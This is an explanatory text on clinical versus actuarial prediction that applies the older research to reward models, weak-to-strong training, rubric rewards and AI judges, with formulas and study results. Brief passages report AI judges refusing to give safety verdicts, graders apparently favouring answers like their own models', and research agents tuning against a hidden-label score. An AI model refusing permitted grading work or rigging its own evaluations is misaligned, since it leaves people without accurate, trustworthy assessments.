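Probation officers also work with risk scores. Gottfredson and Moriarty, in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgments in Criminal Justice Decisions*, accept that statistical prediction clearly beats clinical judgment but still want officers to have a say, partly because officers might notice rare facts that a score leaves out. They don't report how often officers are right when they do this.

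Their best evidence for judgment comes from a 2005 study of violence by offenders. Assessors worked through a standard set of risk factors and then gave an overall opinion instead of adding up points. These opinions were as strongly related to later violence as the actuarial scores. This suggests judgment can match a score if people look at the same relevant facts every time. The study doesn't show that an officer who already has a score should depart from it.

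### Screeners who caught faulty scores

The most encouraging field study resulted from a computer fault. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records such as earlier welfare cases and criminal history. For a while, some of the database searches behind the score wrongly returned zeros. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off.

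De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been for 11,802 reports and found that staff had often noticed the errors. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff sent almost 60% for investigation if the true score was higher than the displayed one, and only about 30% otherwise. Some families should have carried a flag that made investigation the default. Staff investigated these families about as often when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when the flag appeared.

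The visits suggest these were good decisions. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the underscored families in the 11 to 15 range whom staff had sent for investigation, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. Except among the highest scores, they investigated overscored families about as often as correctly scored ones. When the computer flagged a family by mistake, staff still investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for flagged families overall. They needed a supervisor's approval to drop a flagged case, which may have discouraged some of them from doing so.

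These overrides show that people can catch a faulty score, which is easier than improving on a sound one. The staff had heard the phone call and could look up the same records the computer had misread, so a zero in place of a long history was a fairly obvious error. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these workers had learned to screen calls before there was a score and still had time to look at the records themselves. Newer staff who have always had a score might not do as well.

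### Testing for information the model lacks

All of these studies test whether people who override the rule do better than the rule itself. A separate question is whether experts know anything that the rule's data leave out, even if they predict worse overall.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an outcome is the sum of two numbers plus some luck. A model has only the first number and uses it precisely. An expert sees both but notices only whether each is above or below zero, and is inconsistent. The model can easily be more accurate than the expert, but the expert still has information about the second number that no model trained on the first alone could supply.

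Their test for this kind of knowledge compares cases that are the same on paper. Suppose two patients have identical records but only one turns out to need hospital care, and a doctor admits one and sends the other home. If she knows nothing beyond the records, she has an even chance of admitting the right one. The chance that doctors would choose correctly in ten out of ten such pairs by luck is about one in a thousand.

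Few patients have exactly the same records, so the full test goes as follows:

1. Pair up the cases that are most alike in the recorded data.
2. In each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the experts' two verdicts.
3. Work out the total error of the shuffled verdicts.
4. Repeat this many times, and count how often the shuffled verdicts do as well as the real ones.

To test whether doctors use information that isn't in the data, we can pair patients with similar records, swap the doctors' predictions within each pair, and check whether the swapped predictions are as accurate as the originals. If they rarely are, the doctors were probably using something outside the data. The pairs must match closely, because a doctor may simply have responded to a small difference between the records.

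Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with bleeding in the gut. Hospitals have a good actuarial tool for this decision, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine facts about the patient. The score was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but the test gave strong evidence that the doctors' decisions contained information missing from those nine facts.

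This doesn't mean that doctors should override the score whenever they disagree with it, because they would need to know in which cases their extra information is good enough to improve on it. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) tried to identify those cases by sorting 2,893 of these patients into groups with identical entries for all nine facts. This produced 669 groups, most with only a handful of people, which was too few to tell which kinds of patient the doctors judged well.

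Their solution was to use broader groups. They chose a family of simple models that a hospital could realistically use, and looked for groups of patients within which no model in the family could tell who was at higher risk. In symbols, a group *S* qualifies if, for every model *f* in the family,

|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* in *S*)| ≤ α

where *X* is the recorded data, *Y* is the outcome and α is a small number. In other words, inside the group, the models' predictions have almost no relation to what happens. If the doctors' decisions still do, the doctors are adding something that those models can't.

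When the models were small decision trees, seven groups were enough. A hospital can then check each group separately, ask for a doctor's opinion only in the groups where it has improved predictions in the past, and rely on the score in the rest. The doctor's decision becomes an input to a fixed procedure, so nobody has to decide case by case whether to trust the doctor or the score.

Small trees miss a lot, so the doctors' extra information may also be something a more flexible model could find in the same records. The tests on identical patients avoid this problem but use much less data. In both analyses, the hospital's decisions can affect which bad outcomes are discovered.

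A person can have an advantage when predicting their own reactions. According to *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), people predict their own ratings of films better than recommender systems do. In most research on experts and rules, people predict what will happen to somebody else, such as a patient or a defendant. Someone considering whether they'd enjoy a film can draw on memories and moods that aren't in any record of past ratings.

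*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, examines whether a different score would have changed the decision about the same applicant. A large effect would not show whether the scores or the experts were right, since it could mean that admissions readers are sensibly using good information or that they are giving up good judgments of their own.

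### When overrides have helped

Overrides have helped when the person had a relevant fact that was missing or wrong in the rule's data. The Allegheny staff could see a family's real history, and the best bail judges considered factors their algorithm left out, such as mental illness. Extra information wasn't enough by itself, since the weaker judges had the same reports. It also seems to help if people can form their own view without the score. A 2021 study by Fügener and colleagues, cited in *You Know What You Will Like*, found that advice from an AI can reduce the separate knowledge that makes a group of people useful.

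An organisation can often use people's knowledge without letting them override the rule. In 1990 Blattberg and Hoch found that combining a model's forecast with a manager's was more accurate than using either alone. Work by Ibrahim and colleagues in 2021 suggests that asking people for the particular fact they know, instead of a whole forecast, can be better still. In Meehl's example, the family doctor only has to report the professor's broken leg, without estimating how likely the professor is to go to the cinema.

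If experts can override the rule, Meehl wanted them to write down their prediction and how sure they are each time they disagree with it, so that someone could later check who was right. A clinician might be right in 40% of her ordinary overrides but 80% of those she felt certain about. The clinic could then let her override only when she is certain. Another clinician's certainty might be unrelated to her accuracy, as Kahneman's was when he assessed officer candidates.

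Finding out whether a person's overrides are good takes a long time, though. A clinic needs about 100 overrides to distinguish someone who is right in 60% of them from someone who is right in half. A person who overrides one case in 20 would have to see 2,000 cases to reach that number. The bail judges averaged about 600 cases each, and the researchers still couldn't reliably tell which judges were good.

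It would be quicker to pool the records of all the staff and sort them by the reason given for each override. If overrides made because "the file is missing an earlier conviction" prove right nine times in ten, everyone can use that reason, including a new employee who has never overridden the rule. A reason that comes up often enough for its accuracy to be measured can also be added to the rule, so people only have to watch for rarer facts.

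## Which kind of prediction rule is a reward model or an AI judge?

A reward model trained on human comparisons is a bootstrapped judge, like the formulas Goldberg fitted to the judgments of 29 clinicians. It learns to reproduce raters' verdicts, without any data on outcomes. Other training signals have different counterparts in the older research. Which counterpart fits depends on where the verdicts come from and has little to do with how large or modern the model is.

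| Training signal | Where its verdicts come from | Older counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model fitted to human comparisons | Raters' choices | Bootstrapped judge |
| Scorer fitted to checked results | A record of what turned out right | Actuarial rule |
| Prompted AI judge | A language model's reading of the case | A second clinician, automated |
| Rubric with fixed points | Separate verdicts on listed criteria, added up | Dawes's simple sums |
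| Verifiable reward | A direct check | The criterion itself |

The same network can belong in either of the first two rows, depending on its training labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, notes that the labels for a reward model may come from annotators, expert raters, other AI systems or task verifiers. Suppose a developer has thousands of pairs of computer programs. If raters pick the program that looks better in each pair, a model fitted to their picks is a bootstrapped judge. If the developer tests both programs and labels the one that works as the winner, the same training produces an actuarial rule. Running the tests during training, as with a verifiable reward, involves no prediction except about whatever the tests don't cover.

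Human comparisons are judgments made under instructions and time pressure, though they can look like outcomes because they are recorded as which answer won. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. Developers usually want answers to be correct as well as popular, but if a developer only wants to predict which answer people will pick, the picks are the outcome and a reward model fitted to them is actuarial.

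### Fitting scores to comparisons

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another is a logistic function, written σ, of the difference in their scores. Let *x* be the request, *y*⁺ the answer the rater chose, *y*⁻ the one the rater rejected, and *r* the reward model's score. Training adjusts the model to make the following loss as small as possible over *N* comparisons, in the form given by Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*:

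loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻))

Each comparison adds a penalty that depends on the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. The penalty is about 0.11 if that probability was 90%, 0.69 if it was 50% and 2.30 if it was 10%, so confident errors add the largest penalties.

This is logistic regression on differences in scores, and it is closely related to the regression Goldberg used on his clinicians' 11-step ratings. Adding 100 to every score would leave every probability unchanged, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself.

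### If a quarter of the labels are wrong

Fitting this formula averages out random error, much as Goldberg's regressions did. Take pairs in which one answer invents a reference and the other doesn't, and suppose that a careful rater would always prefer the honest answer. The actual raters are tired, and a quarter of their labels come out reversed at random. (Raters who toss a coin on half the pairs produce the same result, since half of their coin tosses are right anyway.)

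The honest answer then wins 75% of the comparisons. If the reward model gives it a probability *p* of winning, the average penalty is:

−0.75 × log *p* − 0.25 × log(1 − *p*)

The average loss is smallest at *p* = 0.75, where it is 0.56. It would be 0.69 if the model treated the two answers as equal, and 0.79 if it gave the honest answer a 95% chance. The best fit therefore scores the honest answer 1.1 points higher (the natural logarithm of 0.75/0.25). The fitted model ranks the honest answer first every time, even though a quarter of the labels are wrong.

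The same holds when careful raters would themselves disagree. If a share *q* of them would prefer answer A, and a share ε of the labels are reversed at random, the share of labels favouring A is:

*q* × (1 − ε) + (1 − *q*) × ε = ε + *q* × (1 − 2ε)

With ε at one quarter, this is 0.25 + 0.5*q*. It is above half exactly when *q* is, so the majority preference for each kind of pair stays the same, but its lead is halved. A preference of 90 to 10 becomes 70 to 30, and 60 to 40 becomes 55 to 45. Detecting a lead half as large takes about four times as many labels. At ε = 0.5 every pair is split 50 to 50, so no number of labels can reveal which response the majority prefers.

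The majority of five labels on the same pair would be wrong about 10% of the time, and the majority of 25 about 0.3% of the time. Developers seldom buy 25 labels for one pair, but they don't need to if the model can detect a feature that many pairs share, such as an invented reference, and pool the labels from all those pairs.

Simulations roughly support this. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a test with 300,000 comparisons in which 33.6% of the labels differed from the noise-free ones. The scaling trend found with clean labels still held, with a slightly looser fit, and the researchers suspect that it takes more comparisons for the noise to average out. They generated the errors from the Bradley-Terry formula itself, so the errors fell mostly on close calls, which may not be true of real raters' errors.

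A developer who knows the error rate can also correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which puts most real error rates between 5% and 20%, gives a formula for a related method that trains a language model directly on comparisons:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(label as given) − ε × loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

If a quarter of the labels are wrong, this comes to 1.5 times the first loss minus 0.5 times the second. Its average over right and wrong labels equals the loss that clean labels would have given, because the errors cancel.

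All of this assumes that the errors are random. In 1965 Ward and Davis proposed fitting a formula to an institution's past decisions about people and using its predictions to make later ones, which is close to what a reward model does. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's comment on the idea. They expected the formula to remove each judge's fluctuations and, if it was fitted to several judges, their individual quirks, but it would keep any misconception the judges shared.

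### What differs from Goldberg's study

Goldberg's models had 11 weights. The reward models that Le and colleagues trained have eight billion parameters, although training adjusted only a small fraction of them. A large network can learn a rater's valid use of patterns that Goldberg's weighted sums left out (the *C* term in the lens model equation). It can also learn the rater's mistakes, including some too complex for 11 weights to capture, and with enough passes through the data it could memorise individual slips.

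A reward model also starts from raw text. Goldberg's clinicians and formulas both worked from the same 11 numbers, produced by a questionnaire that somebody had already designed. Dawes thought experts were needed to choose what to measure, since they know what to look for. Nobody lists the cues for a reward model. The network learned to represent text during its earlier training, and the reward model's last layer typically turns that representation into one number. In the versions that OpenAI has described, this last step is a weighted sum, the kind of formula Dawes studied.

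The labels usually come from many raters, and comparison data often have only one or a few verdicts per pair, which leaves most of the raters' random error for the fitting to remove. Modelling the average rating of Goldberg's clinicians gained nothing, but all 29 had rated every patient, so averaging had already cancelled most of their random error.

Goldberg noted that the model of the group was exactly as accurate as the average prediction of the 29 separate models. Given enough patients, a formula fitted to one judgment per patient, each from a clinician picked at random, would approach the same weights. Its accuracy should therefore be about .33, which is better than the typical clinician's .28 and slightly worse than the full panel's .35. By analogy, a reward model should usually beat one rater picked at random, but there is less reason to expect it to beat a large panel that reads every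 answer, which few developers could afford during training.

### Chess players and their imitators

Neural networks can outperform the people they learn from, and chess is a clear example because games have winners. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1300. Both played at a rating of about 1500.

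They managed this only when the researchers set the "temperature" close to zero, which makes a network nearly always choose the move it considers most likely. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the right move and 10% choose each of six different blunders. A network that imitates these players faithfully will also blunder 60% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it plays the most popular move, which is the right one. The researchers proved that in their setup plain imitation can never beat the best expert, but picking the most likely move can, even with a single expert who errs at random. A reward model benefits similarly because it gives the higher score to whichever answer most raters prefer, even if the majority is slim.

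A third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, played no better than those players. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less variety in the games, since a majority vote helps only if people make different mistakes. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) likewise gives uncorrelated errors as the condition for this kind of gain. The paper adds that a model can also surpass its sources by learning each subject from whichever expert is good at it, or by combining facts that no single expert knew all of.

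### Strong models with weak teachers

A network can also bring knowledge that its labeller lacks, which Goldberg's formulas never could. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new cases, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They measured success as the share of the possible improvement that the larger model achieved:

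gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was a GPT-2-level model, GPT-2 having been released four years earlier. Adding a term to the loss that let the student keep its confident answers when they differed from the teacher's raised this to nearly 80%. In predicting the human preferences used to train ChatGPT, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

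Averaging can't explain much of this. A weak model tends to repeat the same mistake on the same kind of case, and Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data the student should copy its teacher perfectly and do no better. They think the student does better because it learned much of what it needed in its earlier training, so the weak labels only have to indicate which task to do. Training on more labels can then make the student worse. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, accuracy on the preference task often rose at first and then fell before the student had gone through the data once. If the errors had been purely random, more labels would have kept helping.

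Later theory has made this more precise. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study simple students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. Part of a teacher's squared error is of a kind that the student can reproduce, and the student inherits it. The student filters out the rest, but it also has some error of its own, which would remain even if it learned from perfect labels. In the simplest case:

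- teacher's error = inherited part + filtered part
- student's error = inherited part + student's own error

The student is better than its teacher when the part of the teacher's error that it filters out is larger than the student's own error. This is a more general form of the trade-off in bootstrapping, where a formula gains by dropping a judge's noise and loses by being too simple. The most accurate teacher therefore isn't always the best one. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the teacher's average squared error is 5, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

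A developer can't always tell which case applies without correct labels. From the teachers' disagreements, the developer can see how their errors differ, but not the error they share. Goldberg had the same problem when he looked for his best clinician without using the diagnoses. Li and Cai show that a limited number of correct labels can be enough to tell which case applies.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines how many weak labels to use. Under some conditions, the student beats its teacher only if the number of labels falls within a certain range. Under others, a large enough student keeps benefiting from more labels.

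### Weak-to-strong results in 2026

Later work has recovered much more of the gap on preferences than the OpenAI study did, at least on small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a teacher of half a billion parameters and a student of four billion. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

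Several of the agents' methods compared the weak labels with the strong model's existing internal representations. One method selected the half of the training examples that did best on this comparison and other signs of quality, and trained the student only on those. It recovered 75% of the gap.

The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a score calculated from those labels, which a developer without outcomes couldn't do. Also, when the researchers tried one of the agents' better methods on a production-scale model, Claude Sonnet 4, it gained only half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect they drew out the larger model's own preferences poorly.

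Another option is to use a few correct labels openly. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a small labelled set to train a network that predicts which of the teacher's labels are reliable, then trains the student only on those. The reported results are close to those from training on correct labels throughout. In the older vocabulary, this method combines an actuarial rule with a bootstrapped one, using the first to predict when the second is reliable.

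A reward model's gains on one set of preferences don't always carry over to another. Le and colleagues trained reward models (students) on labels from weaker models (teachers), using six collections of comparisons about helpfulness or harmlessness, and tested each student on other collections of the same type. One student beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on the collection it had trained on, but by only 0.52 on another. Keeping the student's internal representations close to their original state gave the best overall balance, although one student trained this way was still 2.61 points worse than its teacher on a collection it hadn't trained on.

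The preference experiments don't show whether a reward model can outdo people. Their "correct" labels are mostly human choices, so a perfect score would mean matching human judgments that the student had only seen through a weaker model. The chess networks did play better than the people they had learned from, but the result of a chess game doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

### AI judges as second clinicians

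A prompted AI judge is different because nobody has fitted it to verdicts or outcomes for the task at hand. It reads the case and gives an opinion, as a clinician's colleague would. Grove and Meehl wrote that a clinical judge reaches a conclusion "(somehow)", and the same is true of an AI judge. The older warning that putting a judgment on a computer doesn't make it actuarial also applies.

An AI judge may not be a mechanical rule in the strict sense, because it can give different verdicts on the same input. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, set most of their AI judges to a temperature of 0, which makes repeated verdicts more alike. But one judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, accepts only a temperature of 1, which makes its output more random.

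A developer could build an actuarial rule on top of an AI judge by recording how often outputs with each score turn out to be right, and using those rates instead of the scores. The judge's score would then be an input to the rule, like a psychiatrist's impression on Wittman's scale.

If an AI judge is like a second clinician, a developer could average several judges, as Goldberg averaged clinicians. This works badly if similar training leads the judges to make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three AI judges with Jev, a faster kind of model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. On the verdicts where Jev most confidently disagreed with the human labels, the AI judges gave the same answer as Jev 96% of the time, when independent errors would have produced about 50%. Some of these disagreements may be due to mistakes in the human labels, but averaging judges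 that agree this closely cancels few errors.

### Rubrics as rewards

Rubrics are closest to what Dawes recommended, because they separate deciding what to look for from adding it up. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which the reward is a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion:

reward = *w*₁ × *s*₁ + *w*₂ × *s*₂ + … + *w*ₖ × *s*ₖ

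The weights are the points each criterion is worth. If the criteria are pass-or-fail and have equal weights, the formula gives the share of criteria passed, as in *RubricArmor*.

In training, an AI judge nearly always does the scoring for each criterion, much as Einhorn's pathologists rated the separate features of a slide. Many developers have the judge score one criterion at a time, so that a good overall impression doesn't raise every score. Psychologists have known about this "halo effect" in human raters since 1920. When a language model also writes the rubric, people no longer choose what to look for, and the only part of Dawes's scheme that remains is adding up the scores.

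Dawes said that simple sums work when a higher value on each fact points to a better outcome, whatever the other facts are. Many rubric criteria meet this condition, such as whether an answer names the right drug. Others conflict with each other, and equal weights are least dependable in those cases. For example, an answer that covers every exception will tend to fail a criterion that asks for brevity. The developer also has no outcomes for a one-off request, and so can't drop useless criteria the way Goldberg's 1965 formula left out six of the 11 scores.

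Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object that fixed points record how important somebody thinks a criterion is, not how well it separates the answers at hand. If every answer to a request passes a criterion, it says nothing about which answer is best, however many points it carries. They borrow a method from educational testing, where examiners estimate a pupil's ability from which questions the pupil gets right. In its standard form, an answer of quality θ passes a criterion with probability:

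1 / (1 + e^−*a*(θ − *b*))

Here *b* is how hard the criterion is to pass, and *a* is how sharply it separates better answers from worse ones. The method estimates the quality that best explains the pattern of passes and failures. In this standard form, the estimate still depends on a weighted sum of the criteria passed, but the weights now come from the data, and sharper criteria get more weight. Because the method uses no outcome data, the weights reflect how the criteria correlate with one another, not whether they measure anything worthwhile.

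Across four sets of tasks, a four-billion-parameter model trained this way had an average criterion score 1.7 points higher than one trained with a standard method. Dawes would probably have expected a gain of about that size, because the exact weights usually matter little.

*Autorubric* (2026) includes a small example of training a model on rubric rewards, using 402 requests with detailed instructions. Experts had written an average of 7.4 pass-or-fail criteria for each request. The researchers held back a fifth of the requests from training. On these, the average share of criteria passed rose from .756 to .795, and the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. These figures slightly overstate the improvement, because the researchers also used the held-back requests to choose which version of the model to keep. The answers became a third shorter, so the model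 didn't meet more criteria just by writing more.

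## How well do AI judges match or beat human raters?

On some tasks, AI judges agree with human raters about as well as the raters agree with each other, and on others they do much worse. In the broadest recent test, an AI judge could stand in for an additional human rater in just under half of the cases, even with the best-performing prompt. Almost all of this evidence measures agreement with people. Few studies check both the AI judge and the raters against a known right answer, as Meehl's comparisons did.

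### Early comparisons

AI judges became popular after Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that strong ones agreed with human preferences on general chat tasks over 80% of the time (cited in DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*). GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on a much wider range of tasks, using 20 existing data sets with over 70,000 items. They gave the models the original raters' instructions where these were available. The raters included experts and non-experts. As a benchmark, the researchers estimated how closely a single rater matched the raters' combined verdict.

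GPT-4o, one of the best models in the study, did better than a single rater at grading recipes, with a correlation of .78 against .65. It was close on news summaries (.59 against .62) and well behind on English-to-German translations (.63 against .81). On one set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, it agreed with people less often than chance would predict. Agreement on safety tasks was low partly because models often refused to give a verdict and the researchers substituted random ones.

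On graded scales, all the models agreed more with non-expert raters than with experts. They also agreed more with people when judging human writing than when judging text from other models, which is what developers mostly need judges for. The tasks differed between these groups, though, so it is unclear whether expertise or authorship caused the differences.

### Would another person have done better?

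A correlation of .6 with human raters is good if another person would have reached .5 and poor if another person would have reached .8. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this comparison into a test with a yes-or-no answer:

1. Leave out one rater.
2. On each item, see whether the AI judge or the missing rater agrees better with the raters who remain.
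3. Repeat this for every rater. The AI judge passes if it does well enough against at least half of them.

"Well enough" allows for the AI judge being cheaper. The allowance is 10 percentage points when the judge is compared with crowd workers and 20 when it is compared with experts, so an AI judge can do somewhat worse than an expert and still pass.

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models and ten data sets. On nine of the data sets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. With a plain prompt, no model passed on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations that Zheng's team had introduced. The three experts who compared those conversations agreed with each other 66% of the time. GPT-4o matched their majority verdict 68% of the time, but with only 120 items, the test had little power to show that the model was good enough.

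Results also varied within a single task. On images of skin lesions, every model passed on colour but struggled with shape, such as whether a lesion was symmetrical. In a study where four experts graded emotional support for queer teenagers, all the models passed on sensitivity and all failed on four of the other nine qualities. The failures often involved qualities that call for emotional understanding.

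Many data sets don't suit this test because each rater labelled only a few items. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) therefore compare panels instead of individual raters. They draw three human verdicts on each item, replace one with the AI judge's verdict, and compare the panel's agreement before and after the swap. They repeat this on 300 random resamples. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of them, agreement falls by less than a tenth of the raters' own disagreement. For example, if three people agree at .60, their disagreement is .40, and the mixed panel's agreement has to stay above about .56.

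The researchers tested 18 models on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. When the models reasoned step by step, they passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%), and with the best prompt for each case they passed in 95 (47%). The second figure is somewhat inflated, because a model can pass by luck when the best of up to five prompts is chosen after seeing the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 data sets with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17.

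The table shows agreement on some of the text tasks, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

| Task | Three people | Two people and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Two people and GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of restaurant reviews | .72 | .79 | .79 |
| Quality of summaries | .60 | .65 | .54 |
| Moral judgments | .38 | .45 | .39 |
| Preferred answer | .28 | .33 | .24 |
| Persuasiveness | .31 | .06 | .15 |
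| Loneliness | .90 | .57 | .38 |

Gemini and people agree even less than these low figures suggest, because one of the three pairs in a mixed panel is still two people. For the panel's agreement on loneliness to fall from .90 to .57, Gemini and a person must agree at only about .40. On persuasiveness, they must agree slightly less than they would by chance.

The AI judge raised the panel's agreement in 49 of the 71 passes. This resembles Goldberg's finding that a model of the clinicians' average beat the typical clinician. A judge that sticks to the common view will agree with each panel member more than the members agree with each other.

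### Cheaper models and simple baselines

Rao and Callison-Burch made a similar comparison with the cheaper models that developers often use for large grading jobs. On six sets of ratings, they could check how often one rater's score matched the rounded average of the others. The table compares that percentage with how often each AI judge's score matched the rounded average of all the raters.

| What they rated | One human rater | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
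|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language learners' essays | 51 | 14 | 30 | 15 |
| Single turns in a dialogue | 64 | 58 | 61 | 60 |
| Whole dialogues | 65 | 47 | 57 | 47 |
| Long answers to questions | 55 | 72 | 67 | 65 |
| Replies in chats about a topic | 62 | 63 | 66 | 59 |
| Replies in chats with a persona | 73 | 61 | 61 | 58 |

Even the best AI judge did worse than the single rater on four of the six sets. On the essays, the judges were much too strict. The raters put 36% of scores in the top two levels, while none of these three judges put more than about 4% there. A developer with some human scores could correct a consistent bias like this by adding a fixed amount to the judge's scores. The researchers also wrote their own versions of the rubrics, so the AI judges may have lacked conventions that the raters knew.

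The AI judges' clearest win was on long answers to questions, but a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer was right 68% of the time, about as often as the judges. On a set of chatbot reply ratings, always predicting the same score was right 60% of the time, while the three AI judges were right 39% to 55% of the time. Published validations of AI judges should include simple baselines like these, as Dawes did when he compared experts with formulas that weighted every factor equally.

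### Comparisons that favour the AI judge

Several recent papers conclude that an AI judge agrees with people at least as well as people agree with each other, but use a benchmark that is too low. In *M-GATE* (2026), which tests models' grammar and translation in many languages, the average score of three AI judges correlated .78 with the average of three people. Pairs of people correlated about .71. But averages contain less random error than single ratings. If any two raters correlate .71, the averages of two separate panels of three should correlate:

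(3 × .71) / (1 + 2 × .71) = .88

A second human panel would therefore probably have matched the first better than the AI judges did.

The same problem arises when a paper compares one AI judge with the average of many people. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) had 16 experts rate a model's advice, and found that the AI judge agreed more closely with their average than pairs of experts agreed with each other. Most of the experts would also agree more closely with the average than with one another. If two experts' ratings typically correlate at .30, one expert's ratings will correlate at about .51 with the average of the other 15, so an AI judge should have to beat .51.

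In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three volunteers scored people's work without seeing the AI judge's scores. The judge's correlation with their combined scores was similar to the average correlation between two volunteers. This suggests that the judge was slightly worse than one more volunteer would have been, because a rater's scores usually correlate more strongly with a group's combined scores than with another individual's. The tests by Calderon and colleagues and Omar and colleagues avoid this problem by putting the AI judge in a single rater's place.

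### Doctors and other professionals

Medicine has some of the largest sets of expert-graded answers. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains health conversations and criteria that doctors wrote for grading the answers. The model GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored .71 against doctors' verdicts, on a scale from 0 to 1 that counts met and unmet criteria equally. Doctors scored between .57 and .73 against each other, depending on the subject. GPT-4.1 was therefore near the top of the doctors' range, though that range was fairly low.

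Doctors disagree even when the criteria are specific. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan, changing details such as emergency numbers and drug names. Pairs of Japanese doctors then checked answers against the criteria and gave the same verdict 76% of the time. No AI judge could agree with all of them much more often than that.

Results from other medical studies vary widely. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies that correlated AI judges' scores with experts', and the correlations ranged from .40 to .94, with a median of .69. A judge's scores can correlate highly with experts' and still be consistently too generous, which matters if a clinic wants to know whether an answer is safe rather than which of two answers is safer.

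The best-known expert comparison outside medicine is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which collected tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal document or preparing a spreadsheet. Experts in each occupation compared finished work without being told who or what had made it. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The researchers also built an automated grader on GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71%.

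A coin toss would score 50% on this measure, so the experts beat chance by 21 points and the grader by 16. The five-point gap is therefore about a quarter of the experts' margin over chance. The grader was also less reliable at judging OpenAI's own stronger models, perhaps because models tend to favour answers like their own. The researchers excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader couldn't handle them, for example when a task required internet access.

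In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), human graders wrote their own rubrics and scored answers before seeing the AI judge's work. Their scores correlated .54 with the AI judge's and were within ten percentage points of them in 40% of cases, compared with 47% for pairs of human graders. When the graders then saw the AI judge's grading, they found 96% of it acceptable or mainly acceptable. Approving a plausible score is apparently much easier than arriving at the same one independently, so a high approval rate is weak evidence that a judge is accurate.

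### Single answers and whole models

Agreement usually looks much better when researchers average each model's scores than when they compare verdicts on single answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) measured both. Three AI judges and 151 people recruited online rated five traits in the models' answers. The table below uses 300 answers that both groups rated. The first two columns show agreement on single answers, and the last shows how the 25 models' average scores correlated.

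| Trait | People with each other | People with AI judges | People with AI judges, averaged by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | .43 | .51 | .78 |
| Verbosity | .42 | .45 | .53 |
| Responsiveness | .18 | .42 | .62 |
| Boldness | .25 | .16 | .57 |
| Deference | .20 | .12 | .38 |

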